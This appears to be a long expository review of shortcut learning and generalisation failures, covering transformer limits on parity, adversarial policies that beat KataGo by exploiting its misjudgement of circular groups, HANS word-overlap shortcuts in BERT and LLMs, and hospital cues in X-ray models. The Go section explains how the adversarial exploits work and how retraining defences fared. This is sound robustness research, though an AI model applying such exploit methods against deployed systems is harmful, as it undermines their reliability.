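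*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. With a single layer, the answer depends on the digits only through a fixed number of weighted sums. Flipping one digit always changes the parity, but in a typical long string it seldom changes the outcome of comparisons between such sums.

### How depth and written steps lift the limit

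The limit on the cup problem applies to a network whose depth stays fixed as the lists grow. Any two neighbouring instructions combine into a single rearrangement, so a network can merge them in pairs, much as Frydenlund's path-finding program joins connections. The number of layers only needs to grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so 100 instructions take seven rounds of merging.

Chain of thought lets a transformer track the cups without extra layers. The model writes down their order after each instruction, so each new line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. For parity, it can write the answer for the bits read so far, which for 0110 gives 0, 1, 0, 0. With enough written steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation.

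### Hand-set weights for parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity at any length:

1. In the first layer, attention averages over the whole string, which gives the share of ones.
2. Each position compares this share with its own place in the string. If there are k ones, only position k gets a mark.
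3. In the second layer, one attention head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their results shows whether k is odd or even.

The network classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000, but with the low confidence that Hahn's theorem predicts. When n is even, the size of its raw output is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and n = 100, this is about 0.00015, so the network gives the correct answer a probability of 50.004%. Layer normalisation with its small constant set to zero can raise the confidence as close to 100% as desired.

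Chiang and Cholak's transformers did not learn parity through ordinary training. The hand-set weights show that lack of expressiveness can't be the whole reason, but the construction is somewhat artificial. It marks each position with a fraction of the total length, which requires the length in advance. Other constructions rely on hard attention or on layer normalisation without the small constant usually added to the variance.

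Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed all these assumptions with a four-layer construction that uses soft attention, no layer normalisation, and position markers that do not depend on the string's length. However, one of the numbers that marks position 100 is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. The construction shows that a fairly standard transformer can express parity, but training seems unlikely to produce such weights.

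### Sensitivity and steep minima

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difficulty through average sensitivity, the number of single digits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of 101 digits, this average is 101 for parity, about 8 for whether most digits are ones, and 1 for the value of the first digit.

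In a long string, a single digit barely affects an average over all positions. To compute parity, a transformer has to magnify this small effect, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, which divides numbers by their spread and so magnifies them greatly when the spread is small. Hahn and Rofin prove that for parity, roughly,

C × (average of B²) ≥ √(n / log n),

where C grows with the size of the weights and B measures the magnification by layer normalisation. At least one of the two must grow as the strings get longer.

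Hahn and Rofin prove that for long enough strings, even a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity makes many of its answers wrong. Weights that compute parity therefore lie at the bottom of a steep, narrow dip in the loss, which gradient descent can easily miss. This also explains the poor results on longer strings. A network may come close enough to an exact solution to work on 30 digits, but the remaining error matters more as the length increases.

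In the experiments, the loss minimum for parity became sharper as the input length rose from 4 to 30 digits. The minima for three less sensitive functions were much flatter and hardly changed with length. In 39 successful runs on 25 digits, the loss dropped to zero at the same time as sharpness rose rapidly. When a transformer wrote out the running parity, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 digits. Each step depends on only two values, so its sensitivity does not grow with the length of the string.

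These runs also show that transformers sometimes learn parity at a fixed, moderate length. Hahn and Rofin left out the runs that failed, so we can't tell from the figures how often training succeeds. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss around a solution for very long strings, not the path that training takes. Kövér and colleagues address part of what the theorem leaves out by proving that random starting weights almost surely miss the right region.

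The same bias could favour shortcuts on other tasks, because a rule that relies on a few inputs usually has low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the data for random functions of ten digits. To fill in the missing answers, the networks learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones.

### Parallel solutions, exact and approximate

Parity and the cup problem are both automata, machines that move between a finite number of states as they read symbols. Parity needs two states and the cup problem needs 120, one for each possible order. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports experiments in which transformers with 1 to 16 layers learned to give the state after every symbol in random sequences of 100 symbols. They reached more than 99% accuracy on every automaton tested.

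A network with 16 layers cannot go through 100 symbols one at a time, so it must process many of them in parallel. Parallel methods can be exact, such as merging neighbouring instructions or counting all the ones at once. These are shortcuts only in that they take fewer sequential steps.

A network can also be correct only for common inputs. A random string of 100 binary digits contains between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time. A network that classified those counts correctly as odd or even and guessed on all others would score 99.9% on random strings but only 50% on strings with 80 ones. Such a network has learned an easier subproblem that covers only the common cases. The paper predicts mistakes of this kind on counts missing from the training data.

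Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, found what may be a parity shortcut in a different task. Each LEGO problem gives a shuffled chain of statements such as

a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e.

The network has to find the value of every variable. Following the chain from a gives b = −1, e = −1, f = −1, d = 1 and c = 1. The last variable, c, can also be found by counting minus signs. There are two in total, and an even number always makes the last variable +1. The last variable is easy to identify because it appears only once.

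On chains of 12 variables, networks that started from random weights learned the last variable before almost all the others. The researchers suggest that the networks were counting minus signs, which gives the exact value of the last variable but does not work for the middle ones. When the training answers covered only the first five variables and the last one, the networks did much worse on the variables in between than networks trained on the first six.

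The order of learning is only indirect evidence of counting. A more direct test would be to add an unconnected statement and compare the network's answers when it is z = −1 and when it is z = +1. A network that counts every minus sign would change its answer for the last variable, while one that follows the chain would not. If the networks do count, they learn the parity of 12 signs fairly easily, which fits the idea that parity gets harder with length.

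### Comparing the theories with trained transformers

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small four-layer transformers on 19 tasks. They trained the transformers on inputs of sizes from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples each. A task counted as learned if at least one run passed a 90% threshold at the largest size.

| Theory | What it assumes transformers can do | Correct predictions |
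|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Count earlier positions that meet a condition | 16 of 19 |
| Star-free languages | Track the order of events, but not count in cycles | 15 of 19 |
| AC0 | Compute what fixed-depth circuits without threshold gates can | 12 of 19 |
| BAPO | Pass a small, fixed amount of information from earlier to later positions | 12 of 19 |
| TC0 | Compute what fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates can | 10 of 19 |
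| MPC | Exchange limited messages, with unlimited computation at each position | 10 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | Learn functions whose sensitivity grows more slowly than their length | 6 of 9 |

The transformers failed on 11 of the 19 tasks, so a theory that always predicted failure would have been right on 11. Only C-RASP and star-free languages clearly beat that baseline. TC0 and MPC each predicted success on 17 tasks, because they show only which tasks are not ruled out.

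C-RASP is a restricted version of RASP, the programming language that Frydenlund used for path-finding. A C-RASP program can recognise balanced brackets, for example, by checking that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals match at the end. C-RASP cannot express parity, which RASP can express easily. C-RASP's main weakness is that it can't look up information by content, so it wrongly predicted that transformers would fail on the task that an induction head solves.

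Several theories correctly predict that networks will fail at parity, but their explanation, that networks cannot express it, may be wrong. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, the networks got only 50% to 59% of their training examples right, even with strings of eight digits. Only 256 such strings exist, so a network could have solved the task by memorising them. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation.

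The automata experiments had more success with much longer sequences, probably in part because they trained the model on the correct state after every symbol. The early states depend on only a few symbols, so the training data include short versions of the problem, much like Frydenlund's nearer targets.

The graph tasks are another reason for caution. All the theories that apply predicted failure on connectivity, and the networks failed even on graphs with eight nodes. But Ye and colleagues' two-layer transformers learned a version of the task on random graphs with 20 nodes. That version used a different input format and included the answer for every pair of nodes. Altabaa and colleagues' networks also did not learn to tell whether a given connection exists until training included an answer for every connection.

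Parity was also too hard for the five language models in the study when they had to answer immediately. When GPT-5 could reason first, it solved parity at lengths up to 128.

In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) prove that if a short C-RASP program solves a task, the number of examples needed to learn it grows roughly in proportion to the network's depth times its width. But their learner draws random weights until some fit all the training data, which could take far too long in practice. The theorem therefore does not show that gradient descent would find the program.

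### Trained networks and compiled ones

Saldyt and Kambhampati compared graph neural networks with trained weights to ones with weights set by hand, using tasks that involve exploring a graph. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the points it has reached before moving further out. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before backing up. Networks trained on either method scored about 99% on graphs of the sizes they had trained on. On larger graphs, they averaged 95% on breadth-first search and 12% on depth-first search.

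Longer training examples do not fully explain the gap, because accuracy was still 93% when the researchers made breadth-first search visit one neighbour at a time. They suggest that training finds shallow, parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. They also cite earlier work in which transformers trained on parity behaved like a program that adds up the digits, although a program that works through the digits one by one would have handled inputs of every length.

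The accurate networks often did not follow the intended algorithm. On breadth-first search, their attention resembled that of the hand-set network only in the early steps. Starting from hand-set weights did not reliably fix this, because further training sometimes moved the network away from the correct solution. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that the same happened to the hand-set BERT for logic puzzles.

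### A rule with a missing entry

In some settings, training finds an XOR rule even when part of the rule is missing from the training targets. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used a row of zeros and ones, where each cell's next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. A two-layer transformer was trained to predict the next four rows. The loss excluded every cell whose value depended on one chosen pattern of three cells, such as 111.

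A learner that relies on similarity will get 111 wrong, because the closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all have the opposite answer. But a wrong value in one row also causes errors in later rows, and some of those errors do count towards the loss.

After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing entry. After 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs on patterns that had failed at first recovered it. On a related rule, all ten runs succeeded when gradients could flow back through several predicted rows, but none did when the network predicted only one row.

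The network could learn the missing entry because the later rows contained enough information to determine it. The experiment still refutes the claim that transformers can only match new cases to similar old ones, a stronger version of Dziri and colleagues' conclusion about multiplication. It provides little evidence about long strings, because each parity involves only three cells.

### Evidence that would point to expressiveness

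Only a proof that covers every choice of weights can fully establish that a failure is due to limited expressiveness, and even the theorem about one-layer transformers and parity does not give the length at which a network of a given size must fail. Experiments can still provide good evidence if theory predicts how the point of failure should move.

The cup problem would be a good test. Researchers could train transformers of several depths to give the order of the cups after every instruction, since this kind of supervision worked well for automata. As a control, the same networks could add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by 120. That task also has 120 states, but the TC0 limit does not rule it out.

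If expressiveness is the cause, the networks should fail on the cup task beyond a certain length, whatever the training data or method. Each extra layer should raise that length by a roughly constant factor, and writing out the cups' order after each instruction should remove the limit. The control task should not show this pattern. If both tasks fail at similar lengths, or if better supervision moves the limit without extra layers, learnability is the more likely cause.

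## Circular groups in the game of Go

Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and researchers trained them to study a particular failure. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, has learned from more than 100 million games and normally beats any human. But it misjudges a kind of position that amateurs handle easily.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more territory than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. In this small example, black stones (X) form a ring around a few white stones (O), with more white stones outside:

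```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X . O . X O
O X O O . X O
O X . O . X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The ring has five liberties, all inside it. If White fills them before Black captures the white stones inside, Black loses all 16 stones of the ring. In real games the rings are larger, and capturing one often decides the game. KataGo tends to treat its own ring as safe until just before the opponent captures it.

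### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with search. Given a position, the network estimates how good each possible move is and how likely each player is to win. The search explores promising sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to those examined. KataGo learns by playing against itself, training the network to predict the winner and the moves the search favors.

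Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. After they blocked that trick with an extra rule, a new adversary learned to capture rings. It also beat the ordinary version of KataGo, without the extra rule:

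| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but it is not a practical fix. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits to find the move that would have saved the game. It chose a losing move in all five.

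The adversary plays badly. It reached only a novice's rank on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it. In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74 onwards the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves at any time before move 189, but it played elsewhere. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% and then collapses, often a single move before the capture.

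Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a human amateur can stop these attacks practically every time by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. These figures probably understate the problem, because the adversary had learned to exploit KataGo in particular. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Pelrine also beat a KataGo-based program that started with nine extra stones on the board, an enormous advantage.

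### A difference of one stone

In the diagram above, suppose we change the black stone at the ring's upper left corner to white. The other 15 black stones still form one group with five liberties, and the white stones inside still can't get out. But the group no longer loops back on itself, because the black stones on either side of the corner touch only diagonally.

Wang and colleagues made similar edits to full-size positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The edit did not affect any group's liberties, which groups could survive or the best next move, and it changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, so the error depends on the ring itself.

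The researchers then compared the numbers that KataGo's network computes for the two positions. Each layer produces 256 channels, each a 19 × 19 grid with one number for every point on the board. The two positions gave fairly similar numbers in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board.

The same channels stood out in a comparison between the original network and a later version trained on circular positions. They showed no unusual difference when the researchers moved a stone but the ring was already open and stayed open. The channels therefore seem to respond to the ring rather than to small changes in general.

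Wang and colleagues caution that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause of the mistake, because when they gave one circular position to the original and the retrained network, the two began to diverge clearly at around layer 21. The difference across the whole board also looks more like a judgement about who is winning than a count of one group's liberties, which I would expect to show up mainly at that group's stones. The researchers suggest the layer 26 channels as a target for intervention, but they did not alter them to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed.

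### Counting liberties twice

KataGo's network was convolutional in 2023, so each layer combined information only from neighbouring points, and information about a distant part of a group had to travel from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. In an online discussion that year, David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network counts liberties by passing partial totals along the group. For example, if a stone receives a count of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of 4 to the west.

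To see how this can go wrong, suppose that a group consists of four stretches of stones, A, B, C and D, with 2, 1, 0 and 3 liberties. In each round, every stretch passes on its own liberties plus whatever has arrived from the other side. The table shows the total at B, which should be 6:

| Rounds of passing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chain, A–B–C–D | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
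| Ring, with D also joined to A | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 25 |

In the open chain, each liberty reaches B by exactly one route, and the total stops growing once it is correct. In the ring, the same liberties reach B from both directions and are counted again on every lap. A network that counted this way would greatly overestimate the ring's liberties, which would explain why KataGo does not respond to the threat for so long.

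A correct method would have to track where each count came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. Wu argues that training creates little pressure to learn it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common and easy to recognise within a few layers. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple method rarely fails. Link-counting survived in the graph-connectivity networks for a similar reason, as it rarely gave wrong answers on random graphs.

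Wu's main evidence is that when a ring causes a misjudgement, editing the position to break the ring usually removes the error, even if the group inside remains surrounded. This holds whether most of the ring's liberties are outside it or shared with the group inside. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged circular groups.

Wu was more than 70% confident that the main causes are convolution and a shortage of examples, even if some details of this account are wrong. The edits are strong evidence that loops cause the error, but they don't show that the network is counting liberties, because any other method that works only on groups without loops would fail on the same positions.

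The description of the network is also slightly too simple. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published in March 2026, Wu explains that KataGo has components that gather information from the whole board within a single layer, so information can travel further than one point at a time. But a summary of the whole board does not show which liberties belong to which group, so the network might still need to pass counts along the stones.

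In the same interview, Wu describes another rule that fails on rings. It may explain other errors with circular groups, but not KataGo's losses to the adversary. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds, and a group with two real eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye is usually false, and so gives no lasting protection, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, two eyes that count as false under this rule can work as real ones. Applying the rule would therefore make a ring look weaker than it is, whereas the adversary wins because KataGo wrongly rates the ring as safe.

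If Wu is right about the counting, KataGo has learned to solve an easier subproblem. The count is correct for any group without a large loop, so it is not a spurious feature. A lack of expressiveness seems unlikely to be the main cause. The adversary's network is also convolutional and has only 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the version of KataGo it beat. It still learned to judge the rings it creates well enough to win, though it may not judge all other rings correctly.

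### A transformer with the same weakness

If convolution causes the problem, a program with a different architecture should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program like KataGo but with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. The program learned only by playing itself, so it could not have copied the mistake from a convolutional program.

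The researchers estimate that the transformer played at about the level of the best human professionals with 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, an adversary won 78% of its games even at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer using a circular group.

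The project's *Vision transformer* page describes a win by the adversary in which the program did capture the group inside its ring. The adversary then started another group in the same space and captured the ring anyway.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness. The result is strong evidence against a fault peculiar to convolutional networks, but weaker evidence against double counting. Any two stones in a ring have two routes between them, so a transformer that added up liberties along every route could make the same mistake. The transformer may instead have a different internal fault that leads to the same losses, since the researchers did not compare how the two networks judge a ring.

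The transformer also had far less training than the 2022 version of KataGo, about 563 days on one type of graphics processor compared with about 21,700, so its training may have included even fewer large rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play training is the remaining possible cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge, so these positions remain rare in its training data.

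### Retraining on circular positions

If the main problem is a lack of examples, adding them should help. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from circular positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wu also spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Within about two months, KataGo's evaluations of many circular positions had changed dramatically. Wu took this as a sign that such positions had been too rare for the network to learn from.

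By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of its games against the retrained KataGo without search and none of 400 games when KataGo searched. But adversaries that trained against the newer versions found other rings that worked:

| KataGo version | Training on circular positions | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | not given |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | not given |
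| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The rising figures come from different adversaries with different amounts of training, so they do not show that KataGo got worse. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version used a larger, more elongated ring.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 59% of its games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker overall, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final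 version.

The successful attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside. Human players find these differences minor and the defence about equally easy each time. The retrained networks apparently learned to handle many kinds of ring without learning a method that works for all of them. A shortage of examples is therefore part of the problem, but their variety may matter more than their number. Wu points out that rings can combine with many other features of a fight, including shared liberties, eyes of different sizes and several groups at once.

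An adversary searches for the positions that KataGo misjudges most and plays for those, so it can win often even if KataGo judges most rings correctly. According to Go Magic, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position.

KataGo also has a weakness that doesn't involve circular groups. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo could normally recapture one stone, but in these positions a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. More search protected KataGo better against this attack than against circular groups.

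### Testing the mechanism

Wu said in the 2026 interview that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. The best-supported conclusion is that KataGo learned methods that work for ordinary groups but fail on large loops. A plausible guess is that one of these methods is a liberty count that keeps going around the loop.

Researchers could test the miscounting explanation by estimating each group's liberties from the network's activations, layer by layer. If the network counts liberties twice, the estimate for a ring should keep rising after it has passed the true number, and adding one liberty should raise it by more than one. They would then have to replace the inflated estimate with the correct one inside the network and see whether KataGo stops treating the ring as safe. They could also train a network that receives every group's exact liberty count as input. If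 it still misjudged rings, miscounting could not be the whole explanation.

KataGo has changed since these experiments. In July 2026, its training site announced the first official release to support transformers, and in August the project began using transformer networks for its training games. Its strongest network is now a transformer. Also in July, KataGo played the Go champion Shin Jin-seo, who began each game with a two-stone advantage. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points.

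Judging by the earlier vision transformer, the new architecture alone may not protect KataGo from rings. But the old win rates may not apply to the new networks, which are much stronger, and KataGo has had years of training on circular positions. To find out, researchers would have to train a new adversary against the current network, because a test with old adversaries would miss any new kinds of ring that work.

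## Cases from text, medical images and digit recognition

KataGo misjudges large rings partly because they are rare in its training games. A language model can fail for a similar reason if a rule of thumb fits most of its training sentences and the exceptions are too rare to correct that rule.

### Word overlap in sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). MNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses after reading the premises.

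Reusing a sentence's words is an easy way to write another sentence that follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They found 2,158 pairs that support the rule "if the words overlap, answer entailment" and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

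To find out whether models use such rules, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. It has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates and covers three rules. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. The table gives the accuracy in percent of a BERT model trained on MNLI:

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example where the rule fails | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
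|---|---|---|---|
| Made up of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95 | 16 |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99 | 4 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98 | 16 |

The same model scored 84% on MNLI's own test. HANS counts "contradiction" and "neutral" as a single answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. BERT's scores in the last column are far below that, so it was giving the answer that the rules predict rather than guessing.

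People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Paid workers got 76% right on average, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) and when it did not (77%), so word overlap does not seem to explain their mistakes.

### Adding counterexamples

After McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, BERT scored about 100% on all six parts of HANS. Its architecture can therefore express a method that solves these pairs, and the original failure came from the training data.

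One of the other models still got only 26% right on the pairs where the first rule fails. It ignores word order, so it can't tell "The judge was paid by the actor" from "The actor was paid by the judge". Only the first sentence implies "The actor paid the judge", so the model isn't expressive enough to answer correctly for both, whatever its weights.

BERT's perfect score could have come from memorising the templates, so the researchers left some of them out of the extra training data. BERT did well on some of the missing templates. For example, it scored 97% on pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", up from 25% before any extra training.

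However, when they left passive sentences whose hypotheses do follow out of the extra data, BERT's accuracy on those sentences fell from 100% to 0%. The extra data still contained passive sentences whose hypotheses do not follow, so BERT had probably replaced the old cue with a new one, that a passive premise means "no".

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, obtained a large improvement with far fewer examples. They asked whether BERT lacked the necessary grammar or had learned it from ordinary text but did not use it for this task. If BERT had already learned the grammar, training on a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

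They took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled the new sentence as not following from the old one. The table gives average accuracy in percent on HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails:

| Type of sentence | MNLI only | MNLI plus swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
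| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 |
| With a prepositional phrase | 41 | 89 |
| With a relative clause | 33 | 83 |
| Passive | 1 | 13 |
| All types | 28 | 73 |

The overall figure of 73% comes from adding 1,215 pairs. For sentences with a swapped subject and object, 405 pairs were enough to reach 100%, but 101 pairs gave only 53%. Accuracy on MNLI itself did not change.

The added pairs were not designed to teach prepositional phrases or relative clauses, so the gains on both are good evidence that BERT already had much of the necessary grammar. By contrast, it had little chance to learn forward chaining from ordinary text. This difference may explain why a few hundred examples helped so much here, while rebalancing millions of logic puzzles left most of BERT's errors in place.

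Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's knowledge of passives was too weak. The architecture can still express that knowledge, since BERT handled passives perfectly after training on the 30,000 extra pairs.

### One hundred runs of the same training

The averages in the "MNLI only" column hide large differences between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer.

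All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of its questions on average. Their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0% to 66% for sentence pairs with a swapped subject and object, and from 4% to 76% for pairs with prepositional phrases. Both kinds belong to the part of HANS where the word-overlap rule is wrong, and accuracy on that whole part ranged from 5% to 55%. Results on the other five parts were fairly consistent across the networks.

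McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. A researcher who trained two architectures once each could easily mistake a lucky run for a better architecture. Conversely, the 0% on swapped sentences in the original HANS experiment came from a single network and was unusually low, since the average over 100 runs was 19%.

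### Do language models still rely on word overlap?

BERT still fails when researchers train it the same way. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails. Training it to discount shortcuts found by an automatic search raised the HANS score to 54.3%, but results varied widely between runs. The ordinary fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although that is correct for only half.

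Large language models can do the task without special training on MNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave several of them HANS pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent where each rule fails:

| Model | Word overlap | Unbroken run of words | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with three MNLI examples in the prompt | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
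| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

The MNLI examples made GPT-3.5 much worse on these pairs. But its accuracy on word-overlap pairs where the rule is right rose from 69.5% to 93.3%, so the examples may have made it more likely to answer "entailment" in general. Writing out its reasoning did not consistently help GPT-4, whose accuracy rose to 94.0% in the last column but fell to 61.3% in the middle one.

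Examples had the opposite effect in *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024). Base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral did poorly on HANS without examples but improved sharply with even one, probably because the examples came from the benchmark itself. The researchers found almost no HANS text in the data they used to train two similar models, so memorised answers probably don't explain good scores on HANS.

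In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on sentences with some words removed. A model that can still answer without the words a human reader would need must be using other cues. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) used a similar test on commonsense questions. On two of four datasets, models trained with part of each question missing did almost as well as models trained on the full questions.

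Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new test pairs with the help of two other language models, based on text more recent than the tested models' training data. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as "not" in contradictions. The researchers then measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained:

| Words removed | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without the cues |
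|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

With the nouns removed and words like "not" left in place, the models kept more of their advantage on the pairs with cues. Removing words like "not" reversed the pattern. These models can therefore still use the cues, but they don't depend on them, since they got 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs right when all the words were present.

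BERT's original failure was much more serious, because it gave the wrong answer when the cue was misleading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test the hosted models on HANS, and they suggest that these models may rely on unmeasured cues, such as word overlap. The models' good scores on cue-free pairs make a failure as severe as BERT's unlikely, but misleading word overlap could still cause some errors.

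### Recognising the hospital in a chest X-ray

Paid workers introduced the cue in MNLI through their writing habits. In medical images, a cue can come from where staff took the picture.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested the networks on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

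A network trained to detect pneumonia on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Part of the 0.931 may have come from recognising the hospital, since pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. A program using only the hospital to rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of 0.861.

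A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced its answers highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers to show the patient's left or right side.

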